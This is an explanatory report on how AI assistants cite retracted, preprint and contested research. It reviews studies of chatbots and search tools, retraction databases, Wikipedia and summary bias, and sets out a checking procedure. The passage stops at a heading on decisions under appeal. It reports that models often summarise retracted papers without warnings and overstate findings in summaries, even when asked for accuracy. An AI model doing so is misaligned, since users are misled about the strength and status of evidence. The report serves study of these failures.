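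Requiring five correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A tool that answered each question correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right for only about 53% of papers, which is ChatGPT 5's score. The researchers also scored single answers strictly. To avoid overestimating the tools, they marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it. The rule is defensible, because plenty of sound papers are controversial. But it treats a partial warning the same as no warning, so the scores understate how often users had some reason to be suspicious.

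On the first two questions the scoring was lenient in another way, since leaving the retracted paper out did not count as an error. Copilot still included retracted papers without a warning in 2 of the 15 topic overviews, ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 5 and Gemini in 3 each, and SciSpace in 8. The other four tools did so in 6. Some tools may have avoided an error only because they never found the paper. The researchers later checked this with sound papers, and the tools found the paper in question in up to 90% of cases, but these were newer versions of the tools. The researchers asked only the two topic questions about the sound papers, so the study did not measure how often the tools wrongly flag a sound paper as retracted.

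The researchers asked every question twice, and each of the nine tools sometimes did well on one attempt and badly on the other. The mark changed on 2 of 75 questions for ChatGPT 4, on 5 for ChatGPT 5 and on 19 for Consensus. In the test of 61 claims, GPT-4o mini had also given conflicting answers on five, calling each true in one answer and unproven or untrue in another. One check with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence even of how the same chatbot would answer if asked again.

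Metze and colleagues saw a different kind of change when they retested seven of their chatbots in July 2025, using the original prompt and a shorter one. In April the chatbots had sorted the papers into retracted and not retracted, but in July they added a category in between, with phrases such as "worth double-checking". Metze told Retraction Watch that this hedging is useless in practice. That seems too harsh, because a hedge that sends the user to the journal's page does some good, as long as the chatbot doesn't also attach it to most of the sound papers.

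### Does the question or the web access matter more?

The results differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things. Where the test allows it, the last column of the table counts flags only among the retracted papers that an answer used.

| Test | When | Models | Question | Retractions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | September 2024 | GPT-4o mini, no web access | How good is this paper? | None of 217 (some only criticised or corrected) |
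| Gu's team | Published May 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Questions based on the paper | 3 of 5 |
| MIT Technology Review | June 2025 | Elicit, Perplexity, Ai2 ScholarQA, Consensus | Questions based on the paper | None of 5, 11, 17 and 18 |
| Yao and colleagues | Published November 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 | Which study found this? | 46 of 74, 32 of 69 and 0 of 1 |
| Metze and colleagues | April 2025 | 21 chatbots | Which of these are retracted? | Under half of 50 |
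| Labenbacher and colleagues | June to September 2025 | Nine free tools | Topic, summary, then retraction | All five answers right for 0 to 8 of 15 |
| Thelwall | Published April 2026 | GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek R1 70B, no web access | Is this paper retracted? | 18%, 16% and 12% of 161 |

The entry for Gu's team is the least certain because the magazine's figures don't match how Labenbacher and colleagues cite the same study. They say it found that ChatGPT used retracted papers without acknowledgement in more than 70% of prompts.

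Thelwall's two tests come closest to isolating the effect of asking directly about retraction. Both used titles and abstracts without web access, and the second test's 161 papers came from the first test's 217. The share of papers flagged as retracted rose from zero in the first test to between 12% and 18% in the second, which asked the direct question. The tests used different models, so the question may not account for the whole rise, but it can't have helped very much. The first test's failure to flag any retractions was probably due more to information the model lacked than to information it had but omitted.

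Asking whether a paper has been retracted helps more when the model has been given that information. Thelwall's sample of sound papers accidentally included three retracted ones, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When the three models were given the full text and asked directly, they answered correctly in eight of nine cases. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, uploaded a PDF with a large retraction stamp to two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for a summary. Neither warned him that the paper had been retracted. He found that such tools often overlook even a bold stamp unless the user asks about it.

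None of these tests compared the same model with and without web search, so we can't tell how much search helps. Search alone is clearly not enough, since the research tools that MIT Technology Review tried search for papers and still returned retracted ones without mentioning the retractions. Tay's other trials suggest that the kind of search matters. He used two retracted papers, a widely discussed one on mentorship in science and one that hardly anyone had written about. The deep research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web and write a long report, flagged both, relying on a Retraction Watch post for the obscure paper. Among the tools that search academic databases, Ai2 Scholar QA flagged the famous paper and missed the obscure one. Undermind did the reverse, apparently because only its record of the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. Two papers are too few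 to estimate how often these tools catch retractions.

Most of the larger tests used famous or highly cited papers. These are close to the best case for a model without web access, because its training data probably mentioned their retractions many times. It would presumably recognise fewer than 12% to 18% of ordinary retracted papers. The vinegar trial was widely covered in the press, so it would be one of the easier cases for a model whose training data included the autumn of 2025.

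### Are newer models better?

So far, no published controlled test seems to cover the models released in the second half of 2026. *Dead Science Walking*, a June 2026 paper that proposes lower benchmark scores for AI systems that cite retracted work without a warning, still took its figures from the studies by Thelwall and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues. Those studies used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3.

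Published tests of AI assistants go out of date quickly. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of cases, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. The best performer in the test of nine free tools used a model from the GPT-5 family. The base version of GPT-5 is due to be retired in December 2026, seven months after that test appeared in print. Nobody will then be able to repeat the test on the same model, and newer assistants may score higher or lower.

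The most recent evidence is two anecdotes that McIntosh and Agrawal described in October 2026. One is the answer on soy labels, in which ChatGPT recommended a paper retracted in 2017. In the other, they asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data.

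Both questions asked for trustworthy research, which makes the missed flags worse than if they had asked for a neutral overview. But McIntosh and Agrawal don't say which model version they used, whether it searched the web, or how many questions they tried before finding these two. The examples show that ChatGPT could still miss a retraction in the autumn of 2026, more than two years after the notice in one case and nine years after it in the other. They don't show how often this happens.

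## Where does a retraction warning get lost?

A retraction warning can get lost at any of several steps before it reaches someone using an AI assistant. The journal publishes a notice, databases copy it, a search tool retrieves the database record or a new copy of the paper, and the model has to mention the retraction in its answer. Most later papers that cite the work also omit the warning. The most dependable remedy is for the assistant's software to look up each paper by its identifier just before the model writes the answer.

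### The notice and the databases that copy it

A publisher can mark its own copy of a paper as retracted, but not copies that readers have downloaded or authors have posted elsewhere. In one PDF that Tay tried, the only clue was the Crossmark badge, a small "Check for updates" button beside the title. A reader can learn of the retraction by clicking the badge, which a model can't do if it receives only the file's text.

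Databases often disagree about which papers journals have retracted. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) combined the lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch and two large subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 publications that at least one of the four listed as retracted, all four listed only 1,593 (3%). Most of the others were missing entirely from at least one database, so a better measure of disagreement is the 21% that one database listed as retracted and another included without listing a retraction. Scopus lacked the retraction for 32% of the listed publications it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%.

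Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the lists. When the researchers checked 201 entries by hand, 115 were retracted papers and 59 were retraction notices. But *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a wider comparison of 11 databases, also found low agreement. Library Learning Space (2024) reports that databases consistently marked fewer than half of 441 retracted public health publications.

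Databases can also wrongly mark papers as retracted. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, traced one such error in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that many other tools draw on. OpenAlex received data that distinguished retractions from corrections and expressions of concern, but it recorded any of these notices as a "yes" in a single yes/no field, "is_retracted". The journal had corrected but never retracted one of the affected papers, an influential 2020 description of a PCR test for the new coronavirus.

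In *Retractions data update*, Portenoy (2024) announced the repair for OpenAlex and put the number of mislabelled works at about 2,300. OpenAlex had listed 47,720 works as retracted earlier that month, so about one in twenty of those labels was wrong. The bad data were available from 22 December 2023 to 19 March 2024. Elicit told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted. A tool that did this in early 2024 would have dropped the PCR paper from its results, and its users would have had no way to notice.

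OpenAlex now does much better. Gracia found in October 2026 that it flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. The sample came from Retraction Watch's database, which OpenAlex imports, so the result shows that OpenAlex copies that database well, but not how many retractions both lack. Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch avoids calling the database comprehensive, because someone has to check every entry by hand.

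Retraction records also change. *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023* (Si, Salami and Schneider, 2025) lists 208 publications that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but no longer marked that way in July 2024. In spring 2026, Crossref's forum had active discussions about retractions missing from its records and articles that publishers may have marked as retracted by mistake.

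### Later papers that cite retracted work

Researchers go on citing retracted papers and rarely mention the retraction. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) covers 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. By August 2020, other papers had cited them about 169,000 times, and about 28% of those citations came after the calendar year of the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages containing these later citations in open-access articles, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) reports that such studies generally find a rate of about 5%.

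The 5.4% figure is probably slightly too low. Hsiao and Schneider searched for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn" near each citation, and for references to the retraction notice, so they would have missed a phrase like "later discredited". But they also left out citations from the year of the retraction, when many authors could not yet have known about it.

Citations are more likely to acknowledge a retraction when it is famous. Hsiao and Schneider cite an earlier study of Andrew Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism, which found that 72% of citations from 2011 to 2018 acknowledged the retraction. Scientific literature used to train a model would therefore contain many warnings about Wakefield's paper and very few about an ordinary retracted one.

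Most retracted papers get little further attention. In Gracia's random sample, other works cited 53% of the papers at least a year after retraction, but the median was one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. A study listed by Retraction Watch (2026) found a higher rate among retracted articles in the Nature Index, a selection of papers from leading journals, where 94% continued to be cited. McIntosh and Agrawal's example, a paper on TIGIT, is similarly prominent and had received 60 citations since its retraction.

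An assistant can miss a retraction because later papers may repeat the withdrawn result without any warning. In another case study that Hsiao and Schneider describe, researchers followed a retracted paper through two generations of citations and found 23 second-generation citations that relied on its information without citing it directly. Checking the reference lists of those articles would not have revealed the problem.

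An assistant shouldn't reject a paper just because it cites a retracted one. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) covers about 10.5 million biomedical papers, of which about 219,000 cited at least one already retracted paper. Journals later retracted 0.31% of those 219,000, compared with 0.035% of the rest, so the risk was about nine times as high but still very small. The assistant should check whether the particular claim depends on the retracted work. A retracted trial is a problem for a meta-analysis that includes it, but not for a paper that only mentions it in passing in the introduction.

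### Wikipedia

Search engines and language models commonly draw on Wikipedia, where citations of retracted papers can remain for years. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on 900 English pages. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

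For the Wikipedia citations that needed repair, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if someone removed it or added a warning in the main text. They did not count the warnings that a program called RetractionBot adds to the reference list. This strict definition makes Wikipedia look slower than it would to a reader who checks the references, but many people read a page without checking them. Software that copies the body of an article without its references would also lose the bot's warning.

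Editors tended to correct a citation sooner once the bot had flagged it. They were slower with papers that other researchers had cited often, perhaps because such papers seem authoritative. By October 2024, pages that cited a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction in their text had received more than 250 million views. Most of those visitors probably never read the sentence citing the paper, so the figure measures possible exposure rather than how many people were misled.

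### Tests of academic search tools

Tay's tests with a famous and a little-known retracted paper show how much other coverage of a paper can affect whether its retraction warning gets lost. Both papers were from 2020, and he tried to get each tool to retrieve them, usually by turning the title into a question. The journal retracted the little-known paper in June 2021 after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Tay published his results for that paper in June 2025.

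| Tool | Famous retraction | Little-known retraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Gemini deep research | Warning | Warning |
| Ai2 Scholar QA | Warning | No warning |
| Elicit | Warning | Paper not found |
| Undermind | No warning | Warning |
| Primo Research Assistant | No warning | No warning |
| SciSpace | No warning | Paper found only with narrow filters |
| scite assistant | No warning | Paper used only when Tay forced it |

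Ai2 Scholar QA probably identified the famous retraction from other papers that discussed it, so it had no such source in the second case. Undermind relied on the word "RETRACTED" in the title. Neither method is a real check of the paper's status. A tool can also omit the warning even when it has the right record. The ordinary search in scite labelled the famous paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the paper without saying so.

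Tay speculates that some tools push retracted papers far down their rankings, which would explain why three of them had such trouble finding the second retracted paper. The famous paper may have overcome this penalty because so many others had cited it. An incomplete index could also explain Elicit's failure.

*MSK Library's Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a similar test at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The librarians searched three paid tools for a paper on tamoxifen and breast cancer that the journal had retracted on 12 May 2025. The publisher's page and PubMed showed a prominent red warning.

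SciSpace displayed no warning and offered what appeared to be the original, unstamped PDF, so it needed a newer copy. When the librarians asked its chat function about a retraction, it answered that the paper did not discuss this. Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit already had the warning, in a new PDF stamped on every page and a plain-text version with "RETRACTED" throughout, but its summary left the retraction out. This test covered a single paper in 2025, and Consensus has since added retraction data.

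### Why a stamp on the page is not enough

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's NotebookLM, Elicit, SciSpace and scite assistant all summarised Tay's stamped PDF without a retraction warning. If a tool identifies the stamp when the user asks about a retraction, the stamp's text must have reached the model, which left it out because the user had only asked for a summary.

A clear label in the text helps when a model needs it to answer the question. In October 2026, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When each passage was dated and labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time.

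This test suggests that larger models can use a dated label reliably, so the software should supply one. But the test was easy because the prompt asked directly which version was correct. It doesn't show that a model would volunteer a warning when someone asks for a summary, so the software should also check that the warning appears in the answer.

### Standards and shared data

In its 2024 recommended practice, NISO tells publishers how to keep a warning attached to a retracted paper. They should put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, with the colon to prevent confusion with titles such as that of a dental paper on "Retracted Teeth". They should also watermark the PDF, print the retraction date on it, link the paper and the retraction notice to each other, and make the notice free to read. Databases that received the original paper should get the new status in machine-readable form.

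Publishers who followed all this would prevent many of the failures above, including Undermind's. But the practice is voluntary, and it can't update a file already saved on someone's laptop. It also treats expressions of concern differently from retractions, and publishers don't generally watermark papers that have one or change their titles, so a tool that looks only for "RETRACTED" will miss them.

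Software can get the status from Crossref instead. Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and offers it as a downloadable file, updated on working days. By April 2026 the database held more than 64,000 retractions. *Crossref's Retraction Watch retractions now in the Crossref API* explains that programs can also query the retractions directly. Each result gives the type of notice, its date, the identifier of the affected paper and the source (the publisher or Retraction Watch). The downloadable file also gives the reasons for the retraction.

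According to Oppenlaender, the database separates retractions, expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements, and has 111 codes for the reasons for them. A tool should keep these distinctions and avoid OpenAlex's mistake of reducing them to a yes-or-no retraction label.

### A checking procedure

An assistant's software can take these steps before using each paper, whether the paper came from a search or from the user.

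1. **Extract the identifier.** Most papers have a DOI, a permanent code that is usually on the first page. If the file has none, match the title, authors and year, and treat an uncertain match as unchecked. A preprint normally has its own DOI, so look for the journal version too.
2. **Look up the status.** Search Crossref's data, including the entries from Retraction Watch, for notices about that DOI. Record the type of each notice and put them in order of date, since a reinstatement may follow a retraction. If sources disagree, open the publisher's page and read the notice.
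3. **Date the check.** Save the date and the source with the result, and repeat the check when someone asks again later. If the lookup fails, record that the status is unknown, not that the paper is sound.
4. **Exclude or label the paper.** Choose according to what the user has asked for and the type of notice.
5. **Attach the notice to the text.** Retrieval software often cuts a paper into short passages, so a warning on the first page may never reach the model. Put the status, its date and the reason at the top of every passage.
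6. **Check the answer.** If the draft cites a labelled paper without its status, have the software add the warning. Tay recommends a simple text-matching rule for this instead of relying on the model.

The April 2024 PDF of the vinegar trial has no retraction warning. The software would read the DOI, find the retraction of 23 September 2025 and put the notice above each passage, so the model would have the information even though the file had never changed.

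The procedure would not be enough for the vinegar meta-analysis that includes the trial, because it would check only the status of the meta-analysis itself. For reviews and meta-analyses, the software should also look up the pooled studies. If a pooled study has since been retracted, the assistant should warn that the combined result may change, and look for a newer analysis without that study.

Someone without such software can do much of this manually by opening the publisher's page and searching for the paper in PubMed or the Retraction Watch database.

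### Is it better to exclude a retracted paper or to label it?

Excluding retracted papers is better than labelling them when someone asks a general question, such as whether a supplement works. A retracted paper should carry no weight as evidence, and a model can't misquote a paper it never receives. If the paper is only labelled, the model may drop the warning, as the tests with stamped PDFs showed. Scopus AI already filters out retracted papers, and Tay recommends this as the default. A filter can still miss some papers, as happened with Consensus even after it added retraction data.

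Excluding retracted papers has two weaknesses. If a database wrongly marks a sound paper as retracted, the user never sees the paper and can't spot the mistake, whereas a wrong label gives the user something to check. Exclusion also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The model may still repeat the withdrawn result from memory after the filter has removed the one document that carried a warning, and models without web access recognise few retractions, even famous ones.

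Labelling a retracted paper is better than omitting it when the user names the paper, uploads it or asks about a claim it made famous. Someone who asks about the vinegar trial needs to hear that the journal retracted it, and an answer that leaves the trial out might suggest the assistant had missed it. Labelling is also necessary for questions about the history of a field or about research misconduct. Hsiao and Schneider found that authors who acknowledged a retraction most often cited the paper as related work or as an example of problematic science, and both can be legitimate uses.

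The choice can also depend on the reason for the retraction. If a journal has retracted a plagiarised copy, the assistant should exclude the copy and cite the original after checking the original's status. A paper with an expression of concern should stay in the results with a label, because the journal has not withdrawn it.

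## Should a preprint or a contested study be presented as established?

An assistant should normally attribute a finding from a preprint or a contested study to its source and give its status, instead of stating the finding as fact. It can drop the attribution once outsiders have checked the evidence and confirmed the finding, which occasionally happens before peer review. If someone disputes the study, the assistant should also say who disputes which part.

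### Three positions

One position is that an assistant should wait for peer review before it treats a finding as established. An assistant can repeat a finding to thousands of people and has no way to reach them again if the finding is later overturned. It also rarely sees the raw data, so it is poorly equipped to check a study itself. A peer-reviewed paper has at least had critical readers with relevant expertise, and the journal is responsible for correcting it.

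Another position is that the assistant should judge a study by its data, its design and any attempts to repeat it, and treat peer review as just one sign of quality. Acceptance by a journal doesn't make a result any truer, and many published findings fail to replicate. This approach would also let the assistant criticise a weak paper in a famous journal.

The third position is to report the finding with its source and status. "A preprint reports a 44% increase" remains true if the preprint turns out to be wrong, but "AI increases discoveries by 44%" does not. The user hears about the result early and knows to discount it, and the assistant only needs to know the finding's status, not whether it is right. However, users may remember the number and forget its status, and stating the status can make a solid result sound doubtful.

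Each position, applied alone, gives a poor answer in at least one of the following cases.

### A preprint on AI and scientific discovery

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), a preprint by an MIT doctoral student in economics, began to circulate in November 2024. It reported that a large US firm had randomised the introduction of an AI tool for discovering materials among 1,018 of its scientists. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, and patent filings reportedly rose by 39%. The preprint also reported that the output of the top researchers nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

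The paper spread quickly. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, called it "fantastic", while his colleague David Autor also praised it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists references to it by the US Congressional Research Service in March 2025 and the European Central Bank in April.

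A computer scientist with experience in materials science had already taken concerns to Acemoglu and Autor in January, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*, and MIT had begun a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings. arXiv withdrew the preprint four days later. MIT did not disclose what its review had found, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* later reported that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study.

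The review was confidential before 16 May, so an assistant could not have mentioned it. But a careful assistant could have said, "An unreviewed preprint by one doctoral student reports that scientists at an unnamed US company discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. I know of no independent confirmation, and the result comes from a single firm, so I wouldn't base a forecast on it." The missing name mattered because outsiders could not ask the company whether the experiment had taken place.

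An assistant that waited for peer review would have been safe in this case, but perhaps only by luck. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and we can't know whether its reviewers would have stopped it, since reviewers seldom investigate where data came from. An assistant that judged the evidence itself could easily have been wrong. The abstract describes a randomised design, a large sample and large effects, which are the features an assistant would look for, and the paper convinced two eminent economists. Relying on the base rate wouldn't have helped either, since the conclusions of preprints are seldom reversed.

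The references to the preprint added no evidence, so an assistant that counted Acemoglu, the central bank and the congressional researchers as separate support would have counted one dataset three times. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) distinguishes how well the evidence supports a claim from how strongly its authors word it and how widely other researchers accept it. The materials preprint had confident wording and wide acceptance before any outsider had verified the evidence. A language model learns mostly from wording and acceptance, because those are what the text around a study contains.

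### A prizewinning paper with an expression of concern

The study of chatbots and conspiracy theories by Costello, Pennycook and Rand had far more official backing. *Science* published it in September 2024, after peer review, and in February 2026 it won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, the publisher's annual award for the journal's most outstanding paper. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that participants' belief fell by 20% on average and that the effect had hardly faded two months later. Costello said the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they rechecked all the data.

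In June 2026 *Science* issued its expression of concern about errors that neither peer review nor the prize had revealed. An assistant that relied on peer review would have called the finding established until that month. Peer review was already over, so the rule would not have helped the assistant decide how to present the finding after that.

Reporting only the study's status would also mislead. "*Science* has flagged this study" is accurate, but it suggests that the effect itself is in doubt, which the notice does not state. The notice includes the researchers' report that the result still holds after correction. They have a stake in that conclusion, and before the journal had finished its evaluation, Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings would change.

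Here the evidence is more informative than the label. Errors in the original dataset can't explain why Brendan Nyhan's two independent experiments gave the same result. In one of Costello's follow-up studies, the chatbot reduced belief whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human, and in another it reduced belief in theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. These studies count for less than Nyhan's experiments because they are not independent of the original team. Still, the general rate of one retraction for every four flagged papers is probably too pessimistic for this paper.

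The researchers' deposit of corrected data in September 2026 is not a journal decision, so an assistant should check the paper's page for a correction before calling the matter open or closed. If it finds none, it could answer: "In a 2024 study, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. *Science* issued an expression of concern in June 2026 about errors in the dataset and the screening. The authors say a corrected analysis gives the same result, and another researcher reports reproducing it." The answer should name the model because the public version of the chatbot now uses Gemini.

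### A proof that a computer has checked

Unreviewed work can be established beyond reasonable doubt. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without waiting for peer review. Roughly, the conjecture is that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even when a poor approximation would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, first heard of a possible AI proof through text messages on 11 September. For the next few weeks, a careful assistant could only have called the proof a rumour.

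The release changed that because it included a Lean version of the proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes Lean as a programming language that allows a computer to check proofs. The checker rejects a proof unless every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the file adds no extra assumptions, but that takes far less work than following the whole argument.

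Aaronson (2026) wrote about the new proofs in *The Mathocalypse* the next day, when hardly anyone had understood any of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. Peer reviewers would rightly object to both faults, but correcting them would not affect whether the theorem is true.

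An assistant should say that OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026 and that a computer has checked the proof. Waiting for peer review would withhold a settled result, and giving only the source and status, as in "an AI company's unreviewed manuscript reports a proof", would make the result sound doubtful.

Other results in the same release need separate checks, because not all of the 372 that Aaronson counts have a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, marks which groups of papers have one and quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions, so an assistant should look up the particular theorem and say when it checked.

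Empirical research has no equivalent of Lean. AI models can redo an analysis if they have the data, and *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) measured how closely their results match the published ones. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reached the original conclusion in 80% to 83% of studies, but the average effect they calculated was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24% to 34%. When the results differ, either analysis could be wrong, and even matching results could come from invented data. An assistant can therefore judge the evidence well when all of it is public, as in a proof, but not when the main question is what happened inside an unnamed company.

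### Summaries that go further than the study

An answer that correctly labels a study as a preprint or as contested can still mislead if it states the finding more broadly than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts and 600 on 100 full medical articles. They chose the first four models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025.

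The researchers called a conclusion broad if it dropped a limit on who the result applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, which left out the comparison and the duration and added a claim about safety.

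Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first with a simple request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
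| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the whole study, it almost doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. They also report that the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. This is less reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 40 and narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

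The models also did worse than human experts. For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Those specialists set a high standard, though, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

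The press release for this study claimed more than the paper did. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from Llama 3.3 when it was asked for accuracy, and is the difference between the 93 summaries with broad conclusions and the 20 abstracts with them. The researchers had not assessed whether any of the broader conclusions were false.

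In a later study by the same group, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate 18 research conclusions in different wordings. The study is not a replication, because the models did not summarise anything. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the conclusions about one point more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them about 0.7 points more credible. When asked for the best way to report a result, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests", while ChatGPT-5 chose an unqualified statement in 52% of its answers. The tendency to overstate may therefore have persisted in newer models, but the study did not measure how often it affects their summaries.

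An assistant that has only the abstract may also be misled, because abstracts can overstate findings. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain their doubts. The ratings came from one model and covered one publisher, so they show only how such a model may read an abstract. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use, although this does not prove that the models caused the change.

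The remedy is to keep the paper's limits in the answer. For the dulaglutide trial, the assistant should say who took the drug, what the researchers compared it with and how long the trial lasted. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend that developers have their systems report results in the past tense.

### Who disputes what?

A study is unreviewed if peer reviewers have not assessed it, and contested if someone has raised a specific objection to it. Before May 2025 the materials preprint was unreviewed, but nobody had contested it in public. The conspiracy paper had passed peer review before *Science* flagged it. If an answer calls either paper "controversial", the user still needs to know who objects and whether the objection concerns the data, the analysis or the interpretation.

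A dispute about whether the data are genuine is the most serious kind, because no new calculation can settle it. If the dispute is about the analysis, anyone with sound data can redo it. A dispute about interpretation doesn't change the numbers, so an assistant can report them and explain what each side thinks they mean.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to the study of AI summaries, arguing that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. The objection has some merit. One of the study's examples of a broadened claim is a summary saying that surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the abstract had "was associated", and few readers would be misled by that change. The dulaglutide summary is harder to defend, because a doctor could act on it.

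| Study | Part in dispute | Who raised the problem | What an answer can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and materials discovery | Whether the data are genuine | MIT, after a confidential review | Nobody should use the 44% as evidence |
| Chatbots and conspiracy theories | Errors in the dataset and the analysis | *Science*, after the researchers reported them | The authors say the result holds, and Nyhan reports reproducing it |
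| Broad AI summaries | Whether a broader claim is a mistake | Grawitch | The counts stand, but not every broad claim is an error |

Some objections to a study don't belong in an assistant's answer. Shortly after *Science* published the conspiracy paper, a PubPeer user complained that it gave readers too little information to assess its claims. Others replied that the paper addressed many of the complaints, and the journal's spokeswoman told Retraction Watch that the errors behind the expression of concern were unrelated to the comment. An assistant that cited the comment in 2025 as evidence of a flaw in the data would have misidentified the paper's problem.

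## Should a decision under appeal be presented as established?

While an appeal is under way, an assistant can state firmly that a regulator or court made a decision, and usually that the decision still applies, but it should leave open whether the decision was right. "Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024" reports what the authority did, and remained true after a court annulled the fine in 2026. "OpenAI broke EU privacy law" is true only if the authority was right, and the court did not rule on that.

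### What applies during an appeal

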